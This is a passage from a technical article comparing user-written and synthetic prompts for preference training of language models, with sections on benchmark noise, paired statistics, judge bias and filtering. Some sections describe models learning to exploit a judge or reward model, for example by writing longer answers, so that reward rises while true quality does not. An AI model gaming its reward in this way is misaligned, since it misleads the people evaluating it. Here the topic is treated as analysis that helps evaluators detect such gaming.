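Some of the differences between the two sets are small enough to be chance. A rough check combines the two intervals by taking the square root of the sum of their squares. For reward on the LMSYS test this gives

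$$\sqrt{0.016^2+0.008^2}\approx0.018$$

which is slightly more than the difference of 0.016. Three differences clearly exceed their combined intervals: reward on the validation prompts (0.033 against 0.008), win rate on the LMSYS test (3.2 points against 1.6), and reward on AlpacaEval (0.035 against 0.016). The validation win rate only just does, and the AlpacaEval win rate does not. By the same method, the retained share on the LMSYS test could lie anywhere from about 85% to 100%.

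The published intervals also don't account for how much the results would change with another synthetic dataset or other test prompts, because the repeat runs differed only in the order of the data. For a win rate near 70%, the choice of 1,024 test prompts alone adds about 2.8 points of uncertainty either way. Both trained models answered the same prompts, which cancels part of this error when comparing them, but it isn't possible to calculate how much from the averages.

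### The opposite result on AlpacaEval

On AlpacaEval, training on LMSYS prompts raised the reward by 0.217, and training on synthetic prompts raised it by 0.252, about 16% more. Neither training set came from the same source as AlpacaEval, so this comparison doesn't give a retained share, but it does show that user prompts were not better in general.

In the main text, Sun and colleagues discuss only the results on the validation prompts, and conclude that in-distribution prompts give a higher reward and win rate, as they had expected. They leave the other tests to an appendix, where a table marks the synthetic results on AlpacaEval in bold as the better ones. They omitted these from the main text partly because they wanted to show that a known judge could separate two training sets when MT-Bench, a popular benchmark, fluctuated too much to do so, and the validation curves were enough to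 show that.

Another experiment in the same paper can be used to check these numbers. To study repeated rounds of DPO, Sun and colleagues trained the same starting checkpoint on 120,000 LMSYS prompts, apparently with the same recipe. The next table compares the reward gains from that single run with those from the main experiment.

| Test prompts | LMSYS prompts, three runs | LMSYS prompts, separate run | Synthetic prompts | Synthetic gain as a share of the three-run gain | Synthetic gain as a share of the separate run's gain |
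|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS validation | 0.253 | 0.237 | 0.220 | 87% | 93% |
| LMSYS test | 0.219 | 0.228 | 0.203 | 93% | 89% |
| AlpacaEval | 0.217 | 0.169 | 0.252 | 116% | 149% |

On AlpacaEval, the separate run scored 0.048 lower than the average of the three main runs, although all four used LMSYS prompts. That gap is larger than the difference between user and synthetic prompts. The paper doesn't explain it, and the settings may have differed.

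The order of the rewards is the same on all three tests, so the reversal still holds, but its size is much less certain than the published intervals suggest. The win rates are even less stable. The separate run's win rate on the LMSYS test was 68.0%, only 0.7 points above that of the synthetic prompts, and on validation it was slightly below theirs.

### Why AlpacaEval might favour synthetic prompts

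One might guess that AlpacaEval consists of synthetic prompts, but people wrote most of it. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) lists its five sources:

| Source | Prompts | Who wrote them |
|---|---|---|
| Self-Instruct test set | 252 | People |
| Open Assistant | 188 | Volunteers and other contributors |
| Koala | 156 | Users |
| Anthropic's helpfulness data | 129 | Paid workers |
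| Vicuna | 80 | The developers of the Vicuna model supplied them |

Self-Instruct is also a method for generating synthetic prompts, but people wrote its test questions. At least 725 of the 805 prompts (90%) therefore have human authors.

The collection comes from *AlpacaFarm* (2023), a framework for simulating preference training. Stanford CRFM (2023), the research centre that developed it, studied what visitors typed into a live demonstration of its Alpaca model and combined the five public sets to imitate that mix of prompts.

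The form of the prompts is a better explanation than who wrote them. Wang and colleagues observe that AlpacaEval mostly contains simple prompts with a single requirement, such as "How do I wrap a present neatly?" A model writing prompts from a list of topics would produce many questions like that.

Much of LMSYS would not help a model answer everyday questions, such as how to wrap a present. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* counts 777,453 conversations tagged as English among the million in LMSYS, so a random sample of 120,000 prompts would include nearly 27,000 in other languages. Zheng and colleagues found potentially harmful content in about 5% of the conversations. Sun and colleagues mention no filter for language or safety. NVIDIA had deliberately kept unsafe LMSYS prompts in the preference data for Nemotron-4 340B so that the model would learn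 to tell safe responses from unsafe ones.

On this explanation, the synthetic set had more examples relevant to AlpacaEval, and the LMSYS set had more examples relevant to LMSYS. In the invented example of requests and questions, each training mix likewise does best on the test it resembles.

Difficulty may contribute too. For the *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report*, NVIDIA had Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct answer both synthetic and LMSYS prompts, then scored the answers with the reward model that later served as the ground-truth judge. Answers to the synthetic prompts scored higher for helpfulness on average, and NVIDIA inferred that LMSYS prompts are harder and more complex. The starting checkpoint in the experiment also scored lower on LMSYS than on AlpacaEval (5.284 against 5.383). Training on easier prompts may help most with other easy prompts. However, a low score can also mean that a prompt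 is vague or asks for something the model should refuse.

Another possibility is that the synthetic prompts gave a stronger training signal. *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (2025) measures how much the preference between two responses to a prompt varies from one sampled pair to the next. This variance ranges from near 0 to the maximum of 0.25 across prompts, and training on high-variance prompts gives better results. Sun and colleagues did not match their two datasets on any such measure. But a stronger signal should also have helped on LMSYS, where the synthetic prompts did worse, so signal strength alone can't explain the reversal.

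Sun and colleagues give only the average over all 805 AlpacaEval prompts. Separate results for AlpacaEval's five parts would help to decide between these explanations. If the form of the prompts is responsible, the advantage of synthetic training should shrink or disappear on Koala's user queries. Another test would be to filter the LMSYS training set down to English prompts without unsafe content.

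### How the design affects the result

The same judge labelled the training data and scored the final models. This removes the errors of a learned reward model, so the prompts are the main difference between the two runs. In other runs of the same study, replacing the judge with a learned reward model eliminated most of the gain. Using the same judge for both steps would be a flaw in a study of whether people like the results, since a model can learn the judge's mistakes and score higher for them.

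The judge's verdicts are still only a substitute for people's. On the hardest chat comparisons in RewardBench, it picks the better response 87.1% of the time. Its training data also differs from LMSYS. Over 95% of the prompts came from ShareGPT, where ChatGPT users share their conversations, and Wang and colleagues removed prompts that were not in English or contained code. Many LMSYS prompts are of these excluded kinds, so the judge had no human ratings of similar prompts to learn from. Its scores on them still define success in the experiment, but they are weaker evidence of what a user would want.

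A high retained share could also come from preferences that have little to do with the prompt, such as those for a certain length or tone. The judge learned to predict verbosity separately from helpfulness, which gives some protection against this. But the paper does not report response lengths for the two models, so we cannot tell how much of the shared gain is a change of style.

The starting checkpoint probably makes the synthetic prompts look better than they would on their own. It had already learned from 100,000 LMSYS prompts with answers from Nemotron-4-340B-Instruct, which NVIDIA had trained to score well with the same judge. The checkpoint had therefore learned some of what the judge rewards on LMSYS prompts before preference training began, which left less for more LMSYS prompts to add. The experiment measures only the effect of replacing user prompts in the last stage of training,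 not the effect of having none at any stage.

Such a developer would also lack real user prompts for validation. Sun and colleagues used LMSYS prompts to choose the best saved copy of the model and its settings, even when the training prompts were synthetic. With only synthetic prompts to validate on, a developer might stop training too early or too late for real users, and the retained share could be lower. Selecting on LMSYS prompts may also have lowered both models' scores on AlpacaEval, where other saved copies might have done better.

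The paper does not give the number of synthetic prompts. If there were fewer than 120,000, some of the loss on LMSYS may come from having less data, and the share might rise with an equal number. If there were more, the extra data may have reduced the loss, and the share might fall with an equal number.

The comparison also covers only one synthetic recipe and one model size. Sun and colleagues trained 70-billion-parameter models as well, but only on LMSYS prompts. The theory suggests that larger models might handle conflicting types of prompt better and so lose less from a mismatch, but this experiment can't confirm it.

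### The effect compared with other choices

Several other decisions in the same study changed the results more than the source of prompts did. All figures below are for the eight-billion-parameter model on the LMSYS test, with the judge supplying the preferences.

| Change | Reward before the change | Reward after the change | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic prompts instead of LMSYS prompts (DPO) | 5.503 | 5.487 | −0.016 |
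| SimPO instead of DPO | 5.503 | 5.533 | +0.030 |
| KTO instead of DPO | 5.503 | 5.453 | −0.050 |
| A second round of DPO, on 100,000 new LMSYS prompts | 5.512 | 5.588 | +0.076 |
| Online instead of offline training (RPO) | 5.525 | 5.660 | +0.135 |

SimPO and KTO are alternatives to DPO with different loss functions. RPO, which Sun and colleagues propose, also takes into account how much better the chosen response is. The gain from moving RPO from offline to online training was more than eight times the difference between the prompt sources. A developer with a reliable judge would therefore gain more on this test by sampling fresh responses during training than by replacing synthetic prompts with user ones. However, few developers have a judge they can treat as the truth, and online training depends on the judge's quality.

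The opposite results on the two tests also suggest combining the sources, though Sun and colleagues didn't test a mixture. NVIDIA mixed LMSYS and synthetic prompts for Nemotron-4 340B, in what it describes as a balanced ratio.

*Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a family of open models, describes a search for a good mixture of prompts, evaluated with benchmarks instead of a known judge. Its developers started from a nearly uniform sample of 100,000 examples and varied the share of each type of prompt. They had capped WildChat prompts at 35% before running these tests. Adding more coding prompts lowered the models' scores on coding benchmarks. The developers link this to the contrast between the chosen and rejected responses, which did not reliably correspond to the type of prompt. Matching prompts to the topics of a benchmark is therefore not always enough, because a prompt helps only if the responses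 to it differ in a way worth learning.

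## Why benchmark scores often fail to show whether a model has learned

Sun and colleagues also used MT-Bench to track the models trained on each of their two prompt sets. MT-Bench consists of 80 two-turn conversations, and a judge model scores each answer from 1 to 10. During training, average reward and win rate on the LMSYS validation prompts rose clearly, and both were higher with user prompts. MT-Bench scores fluctuated so much that they showed no clear difference between the two sets, even with three runs of each.

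MT-Bench may be too noisy to show a real improvement, or it may measure qualities that the training did not improve. Mistral Large 2 judged the answers, whereas the models had trained on the preferences of NVIDIA's reward model, and the benchmark's prompts came from neither training set. The experiment can't fully separate these two explanations, but the swings in score between saved checkpoints suggest noise, because a model's real ability is unlikely to rise and fall that quickly.

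### Where the noise comes from

A benchmark contains only some of the questions its developers could have asked. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats them as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population. Another draw, just as good, would give the same model a somewhat different score. Models also sample their responses at random, so a second attempt at the same questions changes the score again. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls these two effects data noise and prediction noise. Their variances add up:

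$$\mathrm{Var}_{x,\epsilon}[A]=\mathrm{Var}_x\big(\mathbb{E}_\epsilon[A]\big)+\mathbb{E}_x\big(\mathrm{Var}_\epsilon[A]\big)$$

$A(x,\epsilon)$ is the model's score on question $x$ with random seed $\epsilon$. The first term on the right measures how much the model's average score varies from question to question, and the second measures how much its score on the same question varies across seeds.

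Training also adds noise, since two runs on the same data in a different order produce different models. The judge may add error too, by scoring the same response differently on two occasions or by consistently favouring one style. Using more test prompts helps average out random variation in the judge's scores, but it doesn't remove the judge's style bias or the differences between training runs.

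| Source of noise | More test prompts | More responses per prompt | More training runs | Paired comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of test prompts | Reduce it | No effect | No effect | Usually reduces it |
| Random sampling of responses | Reduce it | Reduce it | Reduce it | Little effect |
| Differences between training runs | No effect | No effect | Reduce it | No effect |
| Random errors by the judge | Reduce it | Reduce it | Reduce it | Little effect |
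| Consistent bias in the judge | No effect | No effect | No effect | Cancels it only if it affects both models equally |

### How many prompts a comparison needs

If a model has a true win rate $p$ and answers $N$ prompts once each, the standard error of its measured win rate is

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}$$

At a win rate of 70%, the standard error is 5.1 percentage points on 80 prompts and 1.4 on 1,024. The 95% interval on 80 prompts therefore runs from about 60% to 80%. MT-Bench reports average scores, not win rates, but its small prompt set makes those scores imprecise too.

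Comparing two models takes more prompts, because both scores contain errors. Suppose that the models answer separate sets of prompts and the true difference between them is $\delta$. To detect it in 80% of experiments, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no difference, each model needs

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\times 2p(1-p)}{\delta^2}$$

prompts. For a difference of 3 points near a win rate of 70%, that is about 3,700 prompts each. A 1-point difference would take nine times as many.

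A paired comparison gives both models the same prompts and subtracts their results prompt by prompt, which reduces the noise from prompts that are easy or hard for both. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the two models' results, pairing multiplies the required number of prompts by $1-\rho$. A correlation of 0.5 halves the number to about 1,800.

Consider an invented test on 1,024 prompts in which each model's responses compete with those of the starting checkpoint. The models get the same result on 809 prompts. On 123 only the first model wins, and on 92 only the second does, so the first is 3 points ahead. An unpaired analysis puts this lead at 1.5 standard errors, which could easily be chance. McNemar's test, which *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) lists for paired pass/fail results, uses only the 215 prompts on which the models differ:

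$$z=\frac{123-92}{\sqrt{123+92}}\approx2.1$$

The same responses now give reasonable evidence of a difference. The next table shows the smallest true difference that a test would detect 80% of the time, for win rates near 70% and one response per prompt.

| Test prompts | Standard error of one win rate | Detectable difference, unpaired | Detectable difference, paired ($\rho=0.5$) |
|---|---|---|---|
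| 80 | 5.1 | 20.3 | 14.4 |
| 805 (AlpacaEval) | 1.6 | 6.4 | 4.5 |
| 1,024 (LMSYS test) | 1.4 | 5.7 | 4.0 |
| 3,700 | 0.8 | 3.0 | 2.1 |

The 3.2-point gap between user and synthetic prompts on the LMSYS test is too small for one paired run to detect reliably. Averaging three runs makes the gap easier to detect, but a test of 80 prompts would have been very unlikely to show it.

Sampling several responses to each prompt reduces prediction noise. For $K$ responses from each model, Miller gives the required number of prompts as

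$$n=(1.96+0.84)^2\,\frac{\omega^2+(\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2)/K}{\delta^2}$$

Here $\omega^2$ is the variance across prompts of the true difference between the models, and $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances from sampling responses. In Miller's example with 198 questions, sampling ten responses per question instead of one lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. Sampling more responses doesn't reduce $\omega^2$, so the benefit levels off. Even without sampling noise, detecting a 3-point difference would take about 969 questions under Miller's assumptions.

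Wang measured these effects on real models. On HumanEval, a set of 164 coding problems, two typical models must differ by about 11 points to be separated in an unpaired comparison. Pairing lowers this to about 8 points, and also averaging over many responses lowers it to between 2 and 4. These figures are thresholds for significance at the 5% level, so they are less strict than those in the table above. Wang tested only benchmarks with correct answers, and results may differ for chat preferences.

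Miller advises against removing the randomness by setting the sampling temperature to zero, where the model always picks its most probable next word. Doing so changes the model under test and can increase noise in the data. In one of his examples, a model's chances of answering true/false questions correctly are spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature zero, each chance becomes either 0 or 1, and the variance between questions triples.

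These formulas also assume that prompts are independent. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the simple one. The two turns of an MT-Bench conversation are not independent either, nor are synthetic prompts written from a single topic. A thousand prompts on fifty topics may carry much less information than a thousand unrelated ones. An analyst can allow for this by treating each conversation or topic as one unit.

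### Learning curves and repeated runs

A training curve that keeps rising can look more conclusive than it is, because the model is tested on the same prompts at every step. Wang points out that such a curve shows prediction noise but not data noise. In his example, one of two models trained from the same checkpoint scored higher throughout on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems. Unpaired resampling of the problems often reversed the order. A paired analysis put the lead at 1.7 standard errors, and averaging the results over five consecutive checkpoints raised it to 3.5. The lead was probably real, but the separation of the curves wasn't enough to establish it.

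Differences between training runs need separate treatment. A rough formula for the variance of the measured difference between two prompt sources, with $R$ runs of each, is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\Delta)\approx\frac{2\tau^2}{R}+\frac{\omega^2}{N}+\frac{2\sigma^2}{NKR}$$

where $\tau^2$ is the variance between runs and $\sigma^2$ is the variance from sampling responses. If win rates differ between runs with a standard deviation of 1 point, three runs per source leave a standard error of 0.8 points, however many test prompts there are. The spread is itself hard to estimate from so few runs. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* points to Welch's t-test for this situation. With three runs per source, the difference has to reach about 2.8 standard errors to count as significant, compared with 2.3 for five runs.

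A statistically significant difference between two runs may also reflect a real difference in ability that the prompts did not cause. Wang compared pairs of models that differed only in their training seed. On one benchmark, Natural Questions, these pairs produced more significant differences than chance would explain. The models did differ in ability, but a researcher with one run per prompt source could easily attribute such a difference to the prompts.

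### Noise from the judge

If the choice of judge affects the scores, adding test prompts can make a result look more certain than it is. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) studied AILuminate, a benchmark in which judge models decide whether responses are safe. Three judges assessed 141 responses from four models. Differences in the judges' overall leniency accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the estimated safety rate, and disagreements about particular responses accounted for another 16.7%. The wording of the evaluation prompt accounted for less than 0.5%.

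Standard errors that ignored these factors were 53–70% too small in Messing's safety and political-ideology applications. Using three judges and three wordings reduced the error by 49%, at nine times the cost. A design that cost 120 times as much as the original reduced it by only another 5%. Benchmarks with an answer key need a different remedy. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, adding questions helped most because differences between questions made up about 80% of the variance.

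In a comparison of prompt sources, the judge's overall leniency matters less than these figures suggest, because it raises or lowers both models' scores. But a preference for one model's style skews the comparison. For example, if training on synthetic prompts makes a model more formal, a judge that rates formal answers higher will favour that model on every test set.

Such errors can be large. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) reports that prestige cues shifted models' ratings by 12–13 points. According to the paper, these errors can exaggerate or even reverse a relationship, whereas random noise mostly hides it. The setting was business research, so the size of the errors may differ in chat.

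### Which benchmarks can separate models

A noisy benchmark can still be useful if the models' scores are far enough apart. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) tested this on 30 benchmarks in *Signal and Noise*. They defined signal as the gap between the highest and lowest scores of models trained with similar computing power, and noise as the standard deviation of a model's scores over its last few checkpoints. They divided both by the average score. Then they checked whether ranking 25 training datasets by small models' scores gave the same order as ranking them by larger models' scores. The ratio of signal to noise predicted this agreement well, with a correlation of 0.79, but neither measure did so alone.

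For models with one billion parameters, the ratio of the gap between the best and worst datasets to the usual variation late in a single run was 27.9 on TriviaQA, 9.8 on MMLU and 1.2 on the maths problems of GSM8K. Scoring the probability that a model gave to the correct answer, rather than whether it produced that answer, raised the ratio to 7.0 on GSM8K and from 2.0 to 41.8 on MBPP, a coding benchmark.

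Using more questions did not always rank the training datasets more reliably. A selection of 16 MMLU subjects with high ratios was 2.6 percentage points more reliable than the full benchmark. Averaging scores over several checkpoints also raised agreement on the combined score of all 30 benchmarks from 68.9% to 71.3%.

Heineman and colleagues studied pretraining, where different datasets can produce very different models. Two preference-trained models from the same starting checkpoint usually differ less, so the signal-to-noise ratio may be lower in a comparison of prompt sources.

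Testing on many benchmarks also increases the chance of a false positive. With ten independent benchmarks and a 5% threshold on each, two equally good models have a 40% chance of showing at least one significant difference. *evalci* (2026) reexamined a public comparison of several models and found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring ranks were not significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

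### When a precise score measures the wrong thing

Suppose a judge adds 0.4 to the score of whichever response is longer. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the longer of two equally good responses then wins about 60% of the time. A model that has only learned to write longer responses will beat its starting checkpoint at that rate. On 1,024 prompts, the 95% interval runs from 57% to 63%, and on 10,000 it runs from 59% to 61%. The larger test measures the effect of the length bonus more precisely but doesn't show whether the answers improved.

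Length bias can also distort a comparison of prompt sources. A model trained on essay questions may write longer answers than one trained on short user requests, and the judge may reward the extra length. Evaluators can check for this by comparing win rates among pairs of similar length. AlpacaEval has a length-controlled version that estimates what the win rate would be if both responses were equally long. This correction can hide real improvement when a question needs a longer answer.

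Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) found in *Does RLHF Scale?* that reward can keep rising after benchmark scores stop improving. They used PPO to train GLM4-9B, a nine-billion-parameter model, on more than 200,000 prompts covering open chat, maths and code, with a learned reward model scoring the responses. Reward increased steadily throughout training, while scores on MATH (maths) and LiveCodeBench (coding) improved quickly at first and then levelled off.

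Across Hou and colleagues' main settings, MATH scores rose from 48.2 to at most 53.5, and LiveCodeBench scores from 21.0 to at most 25.0. MMLU scores started at 71.4 and ended between 69.4 and 72.2. They note that MMLU depends heavily on what a model learned in pretraining, so a flat score is weak evidence that preference training failed. The training may simply not have targeted factual knowledge.

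The plateau on maths and code is harder to dismiss, because the training data covered both. It also appeared in averages over several runs, so noise is unlikely to explain it. Hou and colleagues suspect errors in the reward model. Responses grew longer during training, especially with GRPO, but they did not test whether length caused the higher rewards. Some of the increase in reward may also have come from better chat responses, which maths and coding tests would not measure.

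Sun and colleagues could test the first explanation in 2025 because they had a ground-truth judge. When they trained a model against a reward model trained to imitate that judge, the reward model's scores kept rising while the judge's scores fell. This shows that reward-model errors can produce a misleading curve, but not that they caused the plateau in Hou and colleagues' study. That plateau is also not a general limit on reinforcement learning, because the study used a learned reward model, whereas a program can check many maths and coding answers directly.

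Sun and colleagues' 70-billion-parameter model beat its starting checkpoint in 85.5% of AlpacaEval comparisons after one round of online training with the ground-truth judge, and in 93.8% after three rounds. The paper reports no human ratings or independent benchmark for this model, so part of the gain may come from fitting the judge's mistakes.

### A procedure for comparing two prompt sources

A comparison has to deal with both noise and bias. Part of the following procedure comes from *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), which looks for changes in models' behaviour using paired comparisons, tests with a known outcome and limits fixed in advance. The same checks apply here.

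1. **Set aside test prompts from each source before training.** About 2,000 independent prompts from each would detect a difference of roughly 3 points in a paired comparison. Near-duplicates, and prompts from the same user or topic, should not appear in both the training and test sets. Each source also needs its own validation prompts, so that the choice of checkpoint doesn't favour one of them.

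2. **Decide which difference would matter.** A result that is not significant does not prove that the sources are equally good. To support that claim, the whole interval has to lie within limits chosen beforehand. With 2,000 prompts, a correlation of 0.5 and win rates near 70%, a 95% interval extends 2 points either way even before differences between runs. A test of equality within 1 point would need a much larger set.

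3. **Train several models on each source.** Five runs would give a better estimate of the variation than three. The starting checkpoint, number of prompts, response-generation method and training settings should be the same for both sources. Generating a new set of synthetic prompts for each run, and drawing a new sample of user prompts, would also show how much the result depends on a particular dataset.

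4. **Test the measurement itself.** Two sets of responses from the same model should show no significant difference in about 95% of repetitions. A comparison with a known difference, such as a clearly improved model against its starting checkpoint, should show one. A benchmark that misses the known difference can't be expected to find the smaller one between prompt sources.

5. **Calculate paired intervals.** For each test prompt, average the scores over responses and runs, then subtract one source's average from the other's. The interval should also include the variation between runs, for example by resampling both runs and prompts. Both models' responses should compete with the same stored responses from the starting checkpoint, which removes some unnecessary noise.

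6. **Score the responses again with a judge not used in training.** A judge from another developer is less likely to share the first one's biases, though it may still share a taste for long answers or miss what matters in a specialised domain. If it compares responses in pairs, it should see each pair in both orders. Average response lengths should accompany the results.

If the two judges rank the prompt sources differently, more test prompts will only make the estimate of each judge's preference more precise. People then need to rate a sample of the responses, preferably with the original user prompts and without knowing which model wrote each response.

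## Comparisons of prompt sources on public benchmarks

Several studies using public benchmarks have found synthetic prompts better than human-written ones. The most direct comparison is in *CoT-Self-Instruct*, a Meta paper by Yu, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025), which compared training the same model on prompts from WildChat users and on prompts written by a language model. The model averaged 46.8 with the user prompts and 53.9 with the synthetic ones. In the LMSYS experiment, however, user prompts did better on tests of LMSYS prompts. Both findings can be right, because the Meta comparison selected its prompts differently and did not test on WildChat prompts.

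### How CoT-Self-Instruct writes and selects prompts

The method starts from about 4,000 real WildChat prompts, selected from 20,000 by an earlier filter. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct sorts these seed prompts into eight categories, such as storytelling, programming and marketing. The method builds each new prompt from two random seeds in the same category, since mixing a story request with a coding request could produce an unnatural prompt.

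The generating model lists what the two seeds have in common, plans a new prompt, and then writes it. Researchers call this written reasoning a chain of thought, hence "CoT".

In an invented example, the seeds are "write a eulogy for my uncle, he ran a bakery" and "best man speech, keep it clean, his gran will be there". The model might list a speech, a family occasion and a limit on tone, and then write "Write a three-minute retirement speech for a school caretaker who hates fuss, mentioning the winter he kept the boilers running." The new prompt serves a purpose that real users have, but it is more complete than either seed. The baseline method, Self-Instruct, also starts from two seeds but skips the list and the plan.

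A filter called Rejecting Instruction Preferences (RIP), which Yu, Yuan and colleagues introduced in *R.I.P* (2025), then selects among the new prompts. CoT-Self-Instruct uses a simplified version. The starting checkpoint answers a prompt $x$ several times, a reward model scores the $K$ responses, and the prompt's own score is the lowest of them:

$$s(x)=\min_{k=1,\dots,K} r(x,y_k)$$

If the responses to one prompt score 6, 5 and 5, and those to another score 9, 4 and 1, RIP ranks the first prompt higher because its scores are steadier. An unclear prompt forces the model to guess, and some of its guesses will be bad. For each pair of seeds, the generator writes 32 candidate prompts and the filter keeps the one with the highest $s(x)$. With 5,000 pairs, the filter selects 5,000 prompts from 160,000 candidates.

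The rest of the design is well controlled. Every condition starts from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which generates 64 responses to each prompt. A reward model, Athene-RM-8B, is used to select the chosen and rejected responses, and every offline condition has 5,000 DPO pairs. The synthetic prompts tend to be more complex and so draw longer responses. To keep responses from growing longer during training, Yu, Lanchantin and colleagues combined the reward for all prompt sources with a length term that favours the shorter of two responses with similar scores.

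### Scores for the three kinds of prompt

AlpacaEval 2 compares the model's responses to the 805 AlpacaEval prompts with GPT-4 Turbo's. The scores below are length-controlled win rates. Arena-Hard has 500 difficult queries that users typed into Chatbot Arena, the website that the LMSYS log comes from. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o judged the responses on both benchmarks.

| Training prompts | Training | AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4 Turbo | AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4o | Arena-Hard, GPT-4 Turbo | Arena-Hard, GPT-4o | Average |
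|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting checkpoint) | – | 27.3 | 21.3 | 32.0 | 27.8 | 27.1 |
| WildChat | Offline | 49.1 | 43.0 | 52.7 | 42.6 | 46.8 |
| WildChat, filtered | Offline | 57.6 | 44.5 | 59.1 | 41.7 | 50.7 |
| Self-Instruct | Offline | 52.9 | 46.0 | 51.8 | 39.2 | 47.4 |
| Self-Instruct, filtered | Offline | 55.2 | 46.1 | 55.6 | 39.5 | 49.1 |
| CoT-Self-Instruct | Offline | 58.5 | 48.6 | 62.0 | 46.7 | 53.9 |
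| CoT-Self-Instruct, filtered | Offline | 63.2 | 49.4 | 60.2 | 45.8 | 54.7 |
| WildChat | Online | 80.1 | 62.7 | 64.4 | 45.5 | 63.1 |
| CoT-Self-Instruct, filtered | Online | 83.2 | 68.7 | 67.3 | 49.3 | 67.1 |

Using synthetic prompts did little by itself to raise scores. Self-Instruct prompts averaged 0.6 points more than WildChat prompts, and after filtering they averaged 1.6 points less. A shorter form of reasoning, in which the model thinks briefly before writing the prompt, gave scores of 46.6 without the filter and 47.1 with it. The advantage appeared only with the full procedure of listing common elements and making a plan.

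Selection accounts for a good part of the gap. Filtered CoT-Self-Instruct prompts beat raw WildChat prompts by 7.9 points, but filtering the WildChat prompts recovers 3.9 of those points. The prompts in the row labelled plain "CoT-Self-Instruct" were also partly selected, because their seeds had passed a filter. When they are compared with filtered WildChat prompts, so that each side has had one round of selection, the difference is 3.2 points, less than half the 7.1 between the unfiltered rows.

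Filtered CoT-Self-Instruct prompts lead filtered WildChat prompts by 5.6 and 4.9 points on AlpacaEval 2 under the two judges, and by 1.1 and 4.1 points on Arena-Hard. The larger leads are near the limit of what these benchmarks can detect. For win rates around 55%, a single paired comparison on 805 prompts reliably detects a difference of about 5 points. All four differences favor CoT-Self-Instruct, but they aren't independent results because the two judges scored the same responses.

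The online comparison is harder to interpret because it compares unfiltered WildChat prompts with filtered synthetic ones. If filtering improved the WildChat results as much online as it did offline, the 4.0-point difference would almost disappear. Online training raised the WildChat average by 16.3 points, about four times the difference between the prompt sources. Sun and colleagues also found that moving from offline to online training mattered far more than changing the prompts.

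### What filtering does to user prompts

The original RIP study shows how much selecting prompts can change the usefulness of a single source. Yu, Yuan and colleagues began with over 250,000 WildChat prompts, removed the non-English ones and about 70,000 near-identical requests for image descriptions, and drew 20,000 from the remaining 190,000. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered each prompt 64 times. The reward model ArmoRM scored the answers, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt formed a DPO pair.

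Their filter keeps a pair only if the rejected response has an above-median reward and an above-median length, and the gap in reward between the chosen and rejected responses is below the median. Only 4,538 prompts passed. The table also includes WildBench, a set of 1,024 difficult WildChat queries on which a judge model scores responses using checklists.

| Starting checkpoint | Training prompts | Number of prompts | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | WildBench |
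|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | – | 20.9 | 21.3 | 33.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | WildChat | 20,000 | 48.4 | 37.9 | 41.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | WildChat, milder rejected responses | 20,000 | 48.2 | 40.7 | 44.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | WildChat, filtered by RIP | 4,538 | 57.8 | 43.1 | 45.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | None | – | 38.9 | 67.5 | 52.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | WildChat | 40,000 | 54.3 | 70.5 | 55.3 |
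| Llama 3.3 70B | WildChat, filtered by RIP | 17,725 | 67.7 | 82.9 | 58.8 |

Discarding more than three quarters of the prompts raised the smaller model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 by 9.4 points. No change of prompt source in the CoT-Self-Instruct table has a clearly larger effect on that benchmark. Comparing filtered synthetic prompts with unfiltered user prompts could therefore show a large advantage for the synthetic ones even if the two sources were equally useful.

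GPT-4 Turbo rated about 32% of the raw prompts as low in quality, but none of those that passed the filter. Many of the discarded prompts were passages from stories, films or code with no question attached. But the filter also changes which users the training set represents. GPT-4 declined to answer about 12% of the raw prompts on safety grounds in at least one of three attempts, and the filter removed all of these. The length test probably also removes many clear questions that have short answers. The filtered set is cleaner but less representative of WildChat, and the trained model's benchmark scores don't show how it handles unsafe requests. Yu, Yuan and colleagues recommend separate safety tests.

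Some of the gain may come from better response pairs rather than better prompts. The lowest-scoring of 64 responses can be an anomaly, such as a refusal or a text that breaks off, and the model learns little from avoiding it. In the row with milder rejected responses, training kept all 20,000 prompts but rejected a response from the bottom quarter of the scores instead of the worst one. This gained more than half as many points as RIP on WildBench (3.0 versus 4.1) and Arena-Hard (2.8 versus 5.2), but none on AlpacaEval 2.

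The gain from filtering also depends on the reward model. Filtering raised AlpacaEval 2 by 9.4 points when ArmoRM scored the responses and by 4.2 points when Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct did. With Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, Arena-Hard and WildBench rose by 1.4 points each. A filter that relies on a reward model may work partly by removing prompts on which that model makes mistakes.

### SynPO and PUGC against UltraFeedback

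Two other studies report that generated prompts beat UltraFeedback, a popular collection of about 61,000 prompts with preferences from GPT-4. UltraFeedback's sources include ShareGPT conversations and question sets such as TruthfulQA, but also the synthetic prompts of UltraChat and of Evol-Instruct, in which a model rewrites prompts to make them more complex. These comparisons therefore don't test synthetic prompts against human prompts alone.

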